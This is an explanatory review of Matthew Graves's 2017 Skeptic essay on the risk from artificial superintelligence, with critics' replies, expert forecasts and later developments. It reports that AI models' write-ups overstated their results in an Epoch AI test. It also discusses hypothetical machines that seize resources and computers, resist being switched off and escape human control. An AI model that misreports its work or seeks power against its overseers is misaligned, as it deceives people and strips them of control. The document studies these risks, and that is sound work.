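# Matthew Graves's "Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence" (Skeptic, 2017)

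## What is the essay, and what was it answering?

*Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017) is an essay by Matthew Graves about the danger of machines far more intelligent than people. Skeptic, the magazine of the Skeptics Society, printed it in volume 22, number 2, and put it online on 8 November 2017. Graves thinks such machines are likely to arrive in the coming decades and that giving them the right goals is a hard technical problem. He wants researchers to start on that problem well before the machines exist.

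At the time, Graves was a staff writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. He had previously worked as a data scientist, applying machine learning to industrial problems. He holds a master's degree in operations research (the mathematics of planning and resource use) from the University of Texas at Austin.

Skeptic was an awkward place for a warning about artificial superintelligence. Its writers spend much of their time debunking extraordinary claims, and the same issue has articles on Area 51, an early nineteenth-century quack medical device and the belief that aircraft trails are poison. The contents page lists Graves's essay first in a special section headed "Artificial Intelligence Danger", followed by two articles that play down the danger.

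Michael Shermer, the magazine's founding publisher, wrote one of them, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat* (listed on the contents page as *Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?*). An existential threat is one to the survival of a civilisation or of the human species. Shermer concludes that fears of an evil machine are unfounded and that people would have time to see a dangerous one coming. Peter Kassan, in *Artificial Intelligence: Simulation, Not Synthesis*, concludes that AI researchers have mostly produced imitations of intelligence and that producing the real thing may be all but impossible.

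Shermer had already argued his case in March 2017 in a Scientific American column, *Apocalypse A.I.* He ended it by saying that no prediction of apocalypse has yet come true, and that we have "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems". In Skeptic he puts AI at the end of a long list of supposed threats to civilisation, from nuclear war and overpopulation to Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. He traces the fear to "one of the oldest myths in history", in which people play God with their technology and lose control of it.

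Graves was writing from inside MIRI, the organisation Shermer was targeting. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is Shermer's "go-to guy" on the risks of AI. Even so, little of the essay is rebuttal. Graves mentions Shermer once, when discussing the objection that the whole scenario is a chain of ifs, and never mentions Kassan. Nearly all the rest is Graves's own case for concern, which a reader could follow without having read Shermer's or Kassan's article.

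### Four terms

Graves defines intelligence as a general ability to solve varied problems, or to find good policies (rules for what to do in each situation) for achieving varied goals. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so it can apply to a brain or to a machine that works nothing like one. This lets Graves reason about the effects of more capable machines without first knowing how anyone would build them. The definition also leaves out consciousness and feeling, which turned out to matter a good deal to his readers.

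Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can solve problems across most domains, as people can. A program that only plays Go is not AGI, even if it plays better than any human. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any person in most domains. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend and value. Makers can build a highly capable system without managing to align it, which is what Graves worries about.

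### The argument in outline

The essay has five parts, each with its own heading, and the argument runs through them in order.

1. Capability: the brain is a mechanism, and machines escape some of the limits that evolution put on it (a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal), so people can probably build AGI, and its abilities need not stop at the human level.
2. Alignment: a capable general machine will pursue whatever goals its design contains, and because more resources help with almost any ambitious goal, even slightly wrong goals can set the machine against people.
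3. Value learning: nobody can write out human values by hand, so the machine has to learn them, and today's training methods might teach it to seize the reward, or to follow a rule that fits the examples and fails elsewhere.
4. The check on his own reasoning: Graves grants that a story with many steps is no likelier than its least likely step, and replies that his case depends on destinations, which many independent paths can reach.
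5. Starting now: nobody knows how long AGI or alignment will take, engineers find it hard to add safety to a system after building it, and a mistake with a superintelligent machine might be impossible to undo.

Graves doesn't make some of the claims that critics often attribute to people in his camp. He doesn't expect AI systems to be malicious. He writes that they probably won't share human motives such as aggression or a lust for power, though they are also likely to lack empathy and fairness. His argument also doesn't depend on machines being sentient, and he allows for sentience only in case high intelligence turns out to require it.

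Graves gives no date for the necessary breakthroughs, which he says could be 15 years away, or 50, or more. The closest he comes to a forecast is citing a 2013 survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that machines would match a typical human in most professions by 2050.

Graves compares two mistakes rather than estimating the probability of catastrophe. He argues that underestimating how hard alignment is would be far worse than underestimating how hard AGI is to build, yet far more work goes into capability than into safety. This argument doesn't need a probability as long as the danger isn't negligible, but Shermer and Kassan think the danger is more or less negligible.

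### How readers took it

The essay drew 22 comments on Skeptic's website. Eight are about consciousness or emotion, which Graves had set aside. One reader said that a system without emotions will not be intelligent. Another thought that most of the discussion depended on a machine becoming self-aware, and concluded that we need not worry until one does. A reader named Bry answered that consciousness is mostly irrelevant to intelligence and that the article doesn't imply otherwise. Two commenters, including Bry, mentioned the Terminator films. Almost nobody discussed the technical middle of the essay, which covers goals, rewards and training examples.

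Shermer's article got more attention from people who work on the subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) replied to it on his blog in September. Émile Torres's reply, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 24 October. Both writers insist, as Graves does, that a machine can do harm without having feelings. Torres doesn't mention Graves, although Graves's essay was in the same issue of Skeptic as Shermer's article. This may be partly because the essay didn't go online until two weeks later.

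The following year Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), a paper on how to deal with false beliefs about superintelligence. Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted it in *AI and the Singularity*. Baum remarks that experts keep having to respond to the same misunderstandings. His clearest example of a false statement comes from Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist on whom Shermer relies. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI, but a recent survey had found 45.

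Baum is more careful about consciousness. He leaves open whether it matters, while many others in the debate hold that anyone who thinks it does is misinformed. He does report the usual counterargument, that what matters is a computer's capacity to affect the world. Graves had in effect adopted this position when he chose his definition of intelligence. Several commenters seem to have rejected that definition, and a reader who does so will find the rest of the essay hard to accept.

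In July 2024, after the arrival of ChatGPT, Shermer returned to the subject in Skeptic with *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. "Protopia" is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for slow, incremental improvement. Shermer gave seven reasons for doubt, several of them from 2017, and repeated the chain of ifs without addressing Graves's answer to it.

Even so, his position had softened slightly. In the heading over the seven reasons, AI is "very likely" not an existential threat, a qualifier missing from the 2017 title. He also recommended a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, as a sober account of the risks. One of the four risks it covers is that people lose control of AI systems that have become more intelligent than they are. In 2024 he most firmly opposed a pause in AI research, because he thought it would hold back life-saving drugs and medical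 treatments.

### What MIRI asks for now

Graves closes by saying that alignment "should probably be a more mainstream priority", especially for AI researchers who think their field has a real chance of success. He refers curious readers to two technical papers, by Taylor and colleagues and by Amodei and colleagues. If alignment proves unexpectedly easy, developers can, in his view, "race ahead faster" on capability. He does not ask for a pause, and the only one he discusses is a plan to push capability as fast as possible, stop at some dangerous threshold and then turn to alignment. He thinks this is a poor plan because developers might by then have to start again with a different design.

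MIRI, his old employer, has since changed its aim. Its 2024 strategy update dates the shift to 2023, when policymakers and others had begun to discuss extinction from AI much more, and an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human machines started to look possible. The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* puts policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research, and gives MIRI's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most advanced systems) worldwide. In the meantime, MIRI asks governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", the controls and procedures they would need to halt dangerous work quickly if they decided to. MIRI still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human machines one day, once people know how to do it safely.

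The reasons are in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for newcomers. Much of the argument is the same as Graves's, including the examples of the birth canal and the game of Go, but the estimates are very different. Graves had allowed for 50 years or more. MIRI's staff wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MIRI's research leadership also put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive government response, while Graves had given no probability of disaster.

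They had also stopped believing that Graves's remedy would work. They thought alignment could take several generations of researchers, and that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one. Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares made the case to a general audience the same year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

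Someone could accept the essay and still reject the halt. Graves's argument requires only that the danger isn't negligible and that some research is worth its fairly modest cost. A worldwide ban would cost enormously more, and justifying it requires much more confidence that the danger is both likely and near. One reader objected to the 2024 announcement on roughly these grounds, writing that MIRI's arguments were largely informal and had produced no major tested predictions in 20 years, so it seemed premature to shut down a whole field because of them.

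MIRI has nevertheless kept to the new course. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the kind of treaty MIRI has in mind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and check one another's compliance, while people would keep access to today's safe applications. When the proposal was published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. In May, MIRI (2026) had repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

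By then the idea of slowing down had some support inside the industry. MIRI's newsletter from the end of June, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), quotes a blog post by the AI company Anthropic that favoured keeping open the possibility of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the first author of one of the two papers that Graves had recommended. A later post on MIRI's blog mentions both a series of incidents involving rogue AI systems and calls for a possible slowdown from chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

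## Will machines surpass people, or does the case hang on a chain of ifs?

The worry starts from the claim that people can build machines far more capable than themselves, whether the proposed response is a worldwide treaty or only some extra research. Graves admits that nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to build an intelligent machine from scratch. But the human brain is a physical mechanism that evolution produced by blind trial and error, so at worst engineers could figure out how it works and copy it. That sets an upper bound on the difficulty. The lower bound is what AI researchers have already managed, since the problem must be harder than that. Graves thinks the range between these bounds is wide, so his guess at how long it will take runs from 15 years to more than 50.

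Graves sees no reason for machines to stop at the human level. A digital brain doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or save calories, so it could be many orders of magnitude larger and faster. He thinks better working memory alone could make remarkable feats possible. He adds that machines became superhuman at arithmetic and Go soon after reaching human level. DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional player in October 2015, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best in the world.

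Shermer accepts part of this. In 2024 he wrote that the size of the pelvic opening limits natural intelligence, but he used the point to argue that machines won't need emotions as mental shortcuts because they don't have this limit.

The argument is good evidence that superhuman machines are possible. It is weaker evidence about how soon they will come, since copying a brain might take centuries. It is also weaker evidence about how far they would surpass people. Graves says only that size and speed help "all else being equal", and both of his examples have fixed rules and clear right answers, unlike running a company or a war.

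### Does it matter if the intelligence is only simulated?

Peter Kassan points out that "artificial" can mean two things. Artificial light is real light that someone has synthesised, while artificial grass is only a convincing imitation of grass. The founders of AI set out in 1956 to synthesise intelligence, but Kassan thinks the field has mostly simulated it. He doesn't think synthesis is impossible in principle, as a perpetual motion machine is, but suggests it may be as infeasible in practice as sending people to the surface of the sun.

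Graves defines intelligence only by what a system can do, which makes this objection much weaker. A flight simulator can't take anyone to Paris, but if a program that only simulates a mathematician produces a valid proof, the theorem is proved. Kassan himself says that artificial grass is good enough to play football on.

He could still argue that a simulation may lack some quality of the original that affects its performance, so a program that imitates intelligent answers might fail on new kinds of problems. That would be a serious objection, but researchers can test it, and the answer may change with each year's machines. The comparison with the sun seems wrong in any case, because evolution has already produced billions of working brains, while nobody has ever stood on the sun.

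### What the experts expected

For the timing, Graves relies on a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine. They also estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of its arrival. The medians were as follows.

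| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Greatly surpassing people within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

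Graves reports Müller and Bostrom's survey correctly, but his two figures, 2050 and 50%, come from the 29 most-cited authors who replied. The whole sample would have made his case look stronger, but he was probably right not to use it, because 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as committed to the idea.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom contacted 28 non-respondents again to find out whether sceptics were staying away, but only three answered, too few to tell. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never": seven people for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark.

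Opinion had been very different a few years earlier. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 respondents said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. That is a harder test than doing most jobs, but the contrast is reason to treat any one survey with caution.

The closest successors come from the research group AI Impacts, whose *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes its question as much like Müller and Bostrom's, with a refined definition. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the later version to 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The median year for a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review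 also warns that the answers depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of all occupations instead, the median moved to 2116, although the two outcomes sound nearly the same.

The newest expert survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

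Both surveys give the year 2050, but for different events. The new test leaves out physical work, and for office work it requires much more than a typical human can do. Its date also applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave a 20% chance that this won't happen. Because of these differences, the two surveys can't show how far opinion has moved since 2013.

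In 2017, Shermer found it reassuring that AI had developed "much slower than predicted". Recent forecasts have tended to predict too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

The 2026 panel came close to doing so again. It forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds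 that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none is especially reliable.

### Five ifs

Even if machines surpass people, disaster need not follow. In 2017 and again in 2024, Shermer quoted Alan Winfield, an engineering professor in Bristol, who argues that disaster depends on a chain of five ifs: people build an AI equivalent to a human; the AI comes to understand fully how it works; it uses this understanding to make itself superintelligent; the superintelligence starts, by accident or malice, to consume resources; and people fail to pull the plug. Winfield concludes that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". Neither he nor Shermer estimates how likely any of the five is.

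The number of links in the chain doesn't settle whether they are all likely to hold, because that also depends on how probable each one is. If, purely for illustration, the five links are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. At 0.9 each, it is 59%.

Graves accepts the logic behind the objection. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a woman called Linda and tended to think she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Extra detail makes a story more vivid and so more believable, but also gives it more ways to be wrong. Graves adds his own example, in which a break in relations between the US and Russia may sound more likely if the story includes a Russian plane shot down over Syria.

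He answers that he has been predicting outcomes and has tried not to rely on any particular path to them. People might reach AGI through better algorithms, through faster hardware, or by using brain imaging to copy what the brain does. If one route fails, another may work, so the probability of reaching AGI is the probability that at least one succeeds. He says the same about alignment, where many mistakes in a machine's goals could lead to the same conflict with people.

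If three independent routes to AGI each have a 0.3 chance of success, again only as an illustration, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. That leaves a 66% chance of AGI, more than double the chance of any single route. Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents were unsure of the route. When asked which approaches might contribute most, 48% picked cognitive science and 40% picked artificial neural networks, the approach behind today's leading systems. Among the people from the AGI conferences, 46% picked copying a whole brain, but none of the most-cited authors did.

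The 66% assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, though. If they share an obstacle, such as a missing theory or a government ban, they may all fail together. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30%, the same as for a single route.

More importantly, the danger depends on two conditions besides AGI: the machine's goals must turn out wrong, and people must fail to correct it in time. If each has a probability of 0.5, a 66% chance of AGI becomes a 16% chance of all three. Graves's reply works against anyone who doubts a particular route to AGI, but his wider case still requires every condition to hold, and someone has to estimate the probability of each.

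Winfield's chain doesn't describe those links well. Simon, a reader of Shermer's column, remarked that the first two ifs are effectively one, since it would be hard to keep a human-equivalent AI from learning how it works. Graves's case also doesn't require the AI to improve itself, because human researchers could go on improving it. And since his case requires only that the danger not be negligible, even the 3% from five coin tosses would justify some research.

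### Putting numbers on the links

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt at such an estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
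| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% the following year. His version of the chain is fairer than Winfield's because none of its premises involves an AI that rewrites itself.

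Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this method in general and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest-sounding probability. People also forget how much they would have learned from the earlier stages coming true, and they leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived the first four stages would have been strong, with much better than even odds in the fifth.

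The objection is a good warning, but multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true and the premises cover every route. Carlsmith tried to do this, though it is hard to imagine honestly what one would believe in a world where four surprising things had already happened. Someone who finds the whole story compelling can just as easily make the opposite error and set every probability at 0.9.

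### The record in late 2026

Nine years later, there is some evidence about the early links in the chain. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so in practice nobody should expect a fast way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only imitate, because no human had a proof to copy. It also shows that AI's superhuman results now extend well beyond Go, to research that people had found too hard.

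Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, also interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI can speed up its own development. The interviewees agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves repeatedly, though those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

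In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, based partly on internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Winfield had imagined a machine that fully understands itself and then redesigns itself, but METR describes people and AI systems improving the next model together, which doesn't require that understanding.

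The estimate startled some forecasters who already expected fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the best human researchers with no AI.

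That is far from the expert panel's date of 2050, even allowing for the different definitions. Much of the case also depends on one report about one company. METR says it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Epoch AI, a research group, got a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

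These findings are consistent with each other. A computer can check a proof, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, but someone inventing a training method has to decide what to try, then wait for slow, expensive experiments to show whether it worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names vague goals and slow feedback as bottlenecks that could hold back automated research. If so, AI could for some time be far better than people at mathematics but mediocre at choosing what to research.

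The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport draws a stronger conclusion in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that many key innovations are missing. He thinks scaling up large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) won't supply them on its own, and he regards the hope that the models will design their own successors as an old futurist trope that avoids the technical details.

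Epoch AI's result gives him some support on that last point. METR's estimate counts against him, because it is an attempt to measure the process he dismisses. Much of the rest is compatible with Graves, who also thought that breakthroughs were missing and that nobody could say how many. Newport stresses that language models are only one part of AI and have little to do with the programs that mastered Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. He doesn't say that any other kind of AI would lead to superintelligence. But even if he is right about language models, he has ruled out only one route to it, and Graves's argument requires only that some route works.

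## Why would a machine without malice come into conflict with people?

Suppose one of those routes produces a machine far more capable than people. Graves expects conflict even if the machine has no aggression or lust for power, because of the job its makers gave it. His argument has six premises.

1. Competition rewards autonomy. The better a system's decisions are, the more its owners gain by taking people out of the loop, and the harder people find it to check those decisions.
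2. The makers will get the machine's goals at least slightly wrong.
3. It is technically hard to specify a goal that isn't open-ended. An open-ended goal is one that more resources or more effort can always serve a little better.
4. A capable system with an open-ended goal will favour plans that acquire resources, because energy, money and computing power help with almost anything.
5. Those resources are limited, so people can't use what the machine takes.
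6. A far stronger party gains little from trade. Rivals often cooperate because they care about each other, or because bargaining pays better than fighting, but neither reason need apply to such a machine.

The danger comes from goals that are both wrong and open-ended. Graves sees nothing to fear in an ambitious machine that fully shares human values, and a machine pursuing a wrong but limited goal would usually do only modest damage.

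Writers disagree about how wrong the goal has to be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) supports the premise that some error is inevitable, because nobody can translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective. It adds that nobody can tell in advance how hard a system can pursue a flawed objective before the flaw becomes serious. Torres compares a nearly right set of values to a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. But in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the counterexample of a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity.

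Leaving a value out of a machine's objective seems to be worse than giving it slightly the wrong weight. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which Graves recommends, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. That is very bad if people care about one of them.

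Graves thinks a system that only answers questions poses much the same risk. Someone who asks it about a power plant design wants a sensible answer with no dangerous hidden subsystems, but that requirement is far easier to express in English than in code. If the system instead maximises the number of questions it gets, or its approval ratings, it might do best by seizing control of whatever determines them.

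This applies only if the system chooses its answers for their effect on the future. A system that gives the most accurate answer to each question, and ignores what happens next, has no reason to prompt more questions. Graves partly concedes this by limiting his claim to systems that are "ambitious" in the relevant way. But developers keep turning question-answering systems into agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how a user states an objective, a language model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and reports back. Such a system can replace human labour, which is the economic incentive Graves had in mind.

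### One strawberry on a plate

Graves argues that expected utility maximisation, the standard mathematical framework for decisions, handles goals with a natural end badly. His example of such a goal is to put one strawberry on a plate and then stop, without having a big effect on the world. An expected utility maximiser gives every outcome a score, called its utility, and weights each score by the outcome's probability. It then picks the plan with the highest total.

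Graves gives no numbers, but some made-up ones show the problem. If the utility is 1 when the strawberry is on the plate and 0 when it isn't, a plan that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Put the strawberry on the plate | 0.99 |
| Do that, then make some extra checks | 0.999 |
| Seize the world's computers to keep checking | 0.999999 |

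The maximiser seizes the computers. This gains it only 0.000999 over the plan with extra checks, but a maximiser takes any gain, however small, and its goal gives no weight to the side effects.

The last row assumes that the machine can seize the computers. A weaker machine would probably fail, and people might switch it off before it delivered the strawberry, so the plain plan would score higher. A goal that produces good behaviour in a weak system can therefore produce terrible behaviour in a strong one.

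A very small penalty would also change the result. If seizing the computers lowered utility by 0.001, that plan would score 0.998999, and the maximiser would choose the extra checks instead. But the penalty would have to cover every drastic plan the machine might find, including those its designers haven't thought of.

### Penalties and thresholds

An obvious remedy is to penalise any plan that has a large impact on the world, but "impact" is hard to define. Taylor and colleagues imagine asking a machine to build a house for a homeless family. The machine shouldn't strip the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should let the new house change the family's life, which is also a large impact.

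One proposal is to compare, on a few key features, the world the machine predicts if it carries out its plan with the world it predicts if it does nothing, and to penalise the difference. A machine asked to build a house could then reduce its penalty by building it and keeping the occupants out. A machine with a large task, such as curing cancer, would run into this problem everywhere, because the task is meant to change the world.

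Taylor and colleagues suggest penalising the machine only for effects that don't follow from achieving its goal. Under that rule, it would not be penalised when the family moves into the house. But it would also not be penalised if the house later fell down on them, and it would be penalised for spending money on bricks. They propose that the machine should ask its operators about such cases, which seems sensible but means giving up on a formula that covers everything.

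Another remedy is a satisficer, a system that stops searching once a plan scores above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, all three strawberry plans pass, so the system picks whichever it finds first, even if that plan is harmful. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would easily pass.

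Graves adds that a satisficer might write and run a maximiser, since delegating to a very capable program is a good way to meet the threshold. But a satisficer has no particular motive to do this. If it considers simple, familiar plans first, it will usually stop at one of them, and Taylor and colleagues agree that satisficing would work in that case. The remaining objection is that nobody has guaranteed it will search in that order, which is weaker than the objection to maximisers.

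Taylor and colleagues find a third idea more promising. Someone first chooses a measure of how likely each possible action is, and a "quantiliser" then picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions. This can make any action at most 100 times as likely as before. A catastrophic action that had a one-in-a-million chance would then have at most a one-in-10,000 chance, whereas a maximiser would be certain to choose it if it scored highest. The difficulty is finding a measure under which the top 1% of actions are both safe and good enough to do the job.

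### Can a machine want anything without feelings?

Shermer rejects the idea that machines would have goals that lead them to harm people. In his 2017 column, he quotes Steven Pinker, who says stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker thinks AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Shermer also relies on the science writer Michael Chorost, who claims that an AI without feelings can't want anything.

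Pinker's objection doesn't apply to Graves's argument, which doesn't require an aggressive machine. Pinker's own claim that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which Torres quotes, even supports Graves. If so, a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, including a disastrous one. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, and it is one of the standard reasons for worrying about AI.

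Torres answers Chorost with examples. People destroy ant colonies when they build suburbs, though they don't hate ants. A bulldozer can wreck a city if someone wedges its throttle forward with a shoe. A heat-seeking missile, an example Torres takes from Häggström, needs no emotions to hit its target. A chess program is more like a superintelligence than the bulldozer is, because it can plan its way around obstacles. It will sacrifice its queen to win without caring about the queen or the game. Graves's argument only requires a machine to "want" things in the sense that it picks actions for their results.

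In his 2024 article in Skeptic, Shermer quotes more of Chorost's argument, which is that an AI that wants things will face rewards and punishments, including punishments from people. To survive among people it will have to develop a moral sense, so by the time it can imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, it will know that this would be wrong. The argument might hold for a machine that people can punish, but Graves is worried about one too strong for people to punish. A machine may also do something even though it knows it is wrong.

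### Does an open-ended goal lead to a grab for power?

A reader of Graves's essay, signing as "awc", asked why people don't try to acquire all the power and resources available, and answered that people recognise competing outcomes. Thorstad similarly says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

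He thinks writers on AI risk tend not to distinguish claims of very different strength. It is fairly obvious that power would help with a wide range of goals, less obvious that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue it, and much less obvious that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Graves's argument depends on something close to the last claim.

The best-known attempt to prove something of this kind is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad explains in detail. In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in room A or room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes, and switching off gets the highest reward in only two of them. With 100 rooms, it would get the highest reward in one case out of 101.

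Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. Roughly, if one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another does, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. They conjecture that agents that give enough weight to future rewards will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad objects that staying switched on is very different from taking over the world. A machine might want to keep its options open so that it can benefit humanity or save the whales. He also thinks we can learn little from shuffling the rewards about what a real machine will do, because a machine acts on the goals it has, and developers don't assign those at random.

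In his neatest objection, the designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a set of 1,000 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are 100 rooms outside, Dreamland contains the top reward in 1,000 cases out of 1,100, so by the theorem's logic most agents would choose to go in. Either the designers can fix the problem by adding harmless states, or counting states is a poor guide to how agents behave. This objection seems hard to answer for anyone who wants the theorem alone to establish the danger.

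Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering people could close options off, for instance by leaving the machine with fewer agents to interact with.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original idea. He was responding in part to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024). Tarsney treats power as the ability to choose from a larger set of lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. He proves that an expected utility maximiser with unknown goals will tend to favour more power in several such senses. Staying alive and acquiring free information usually count as gaining power.

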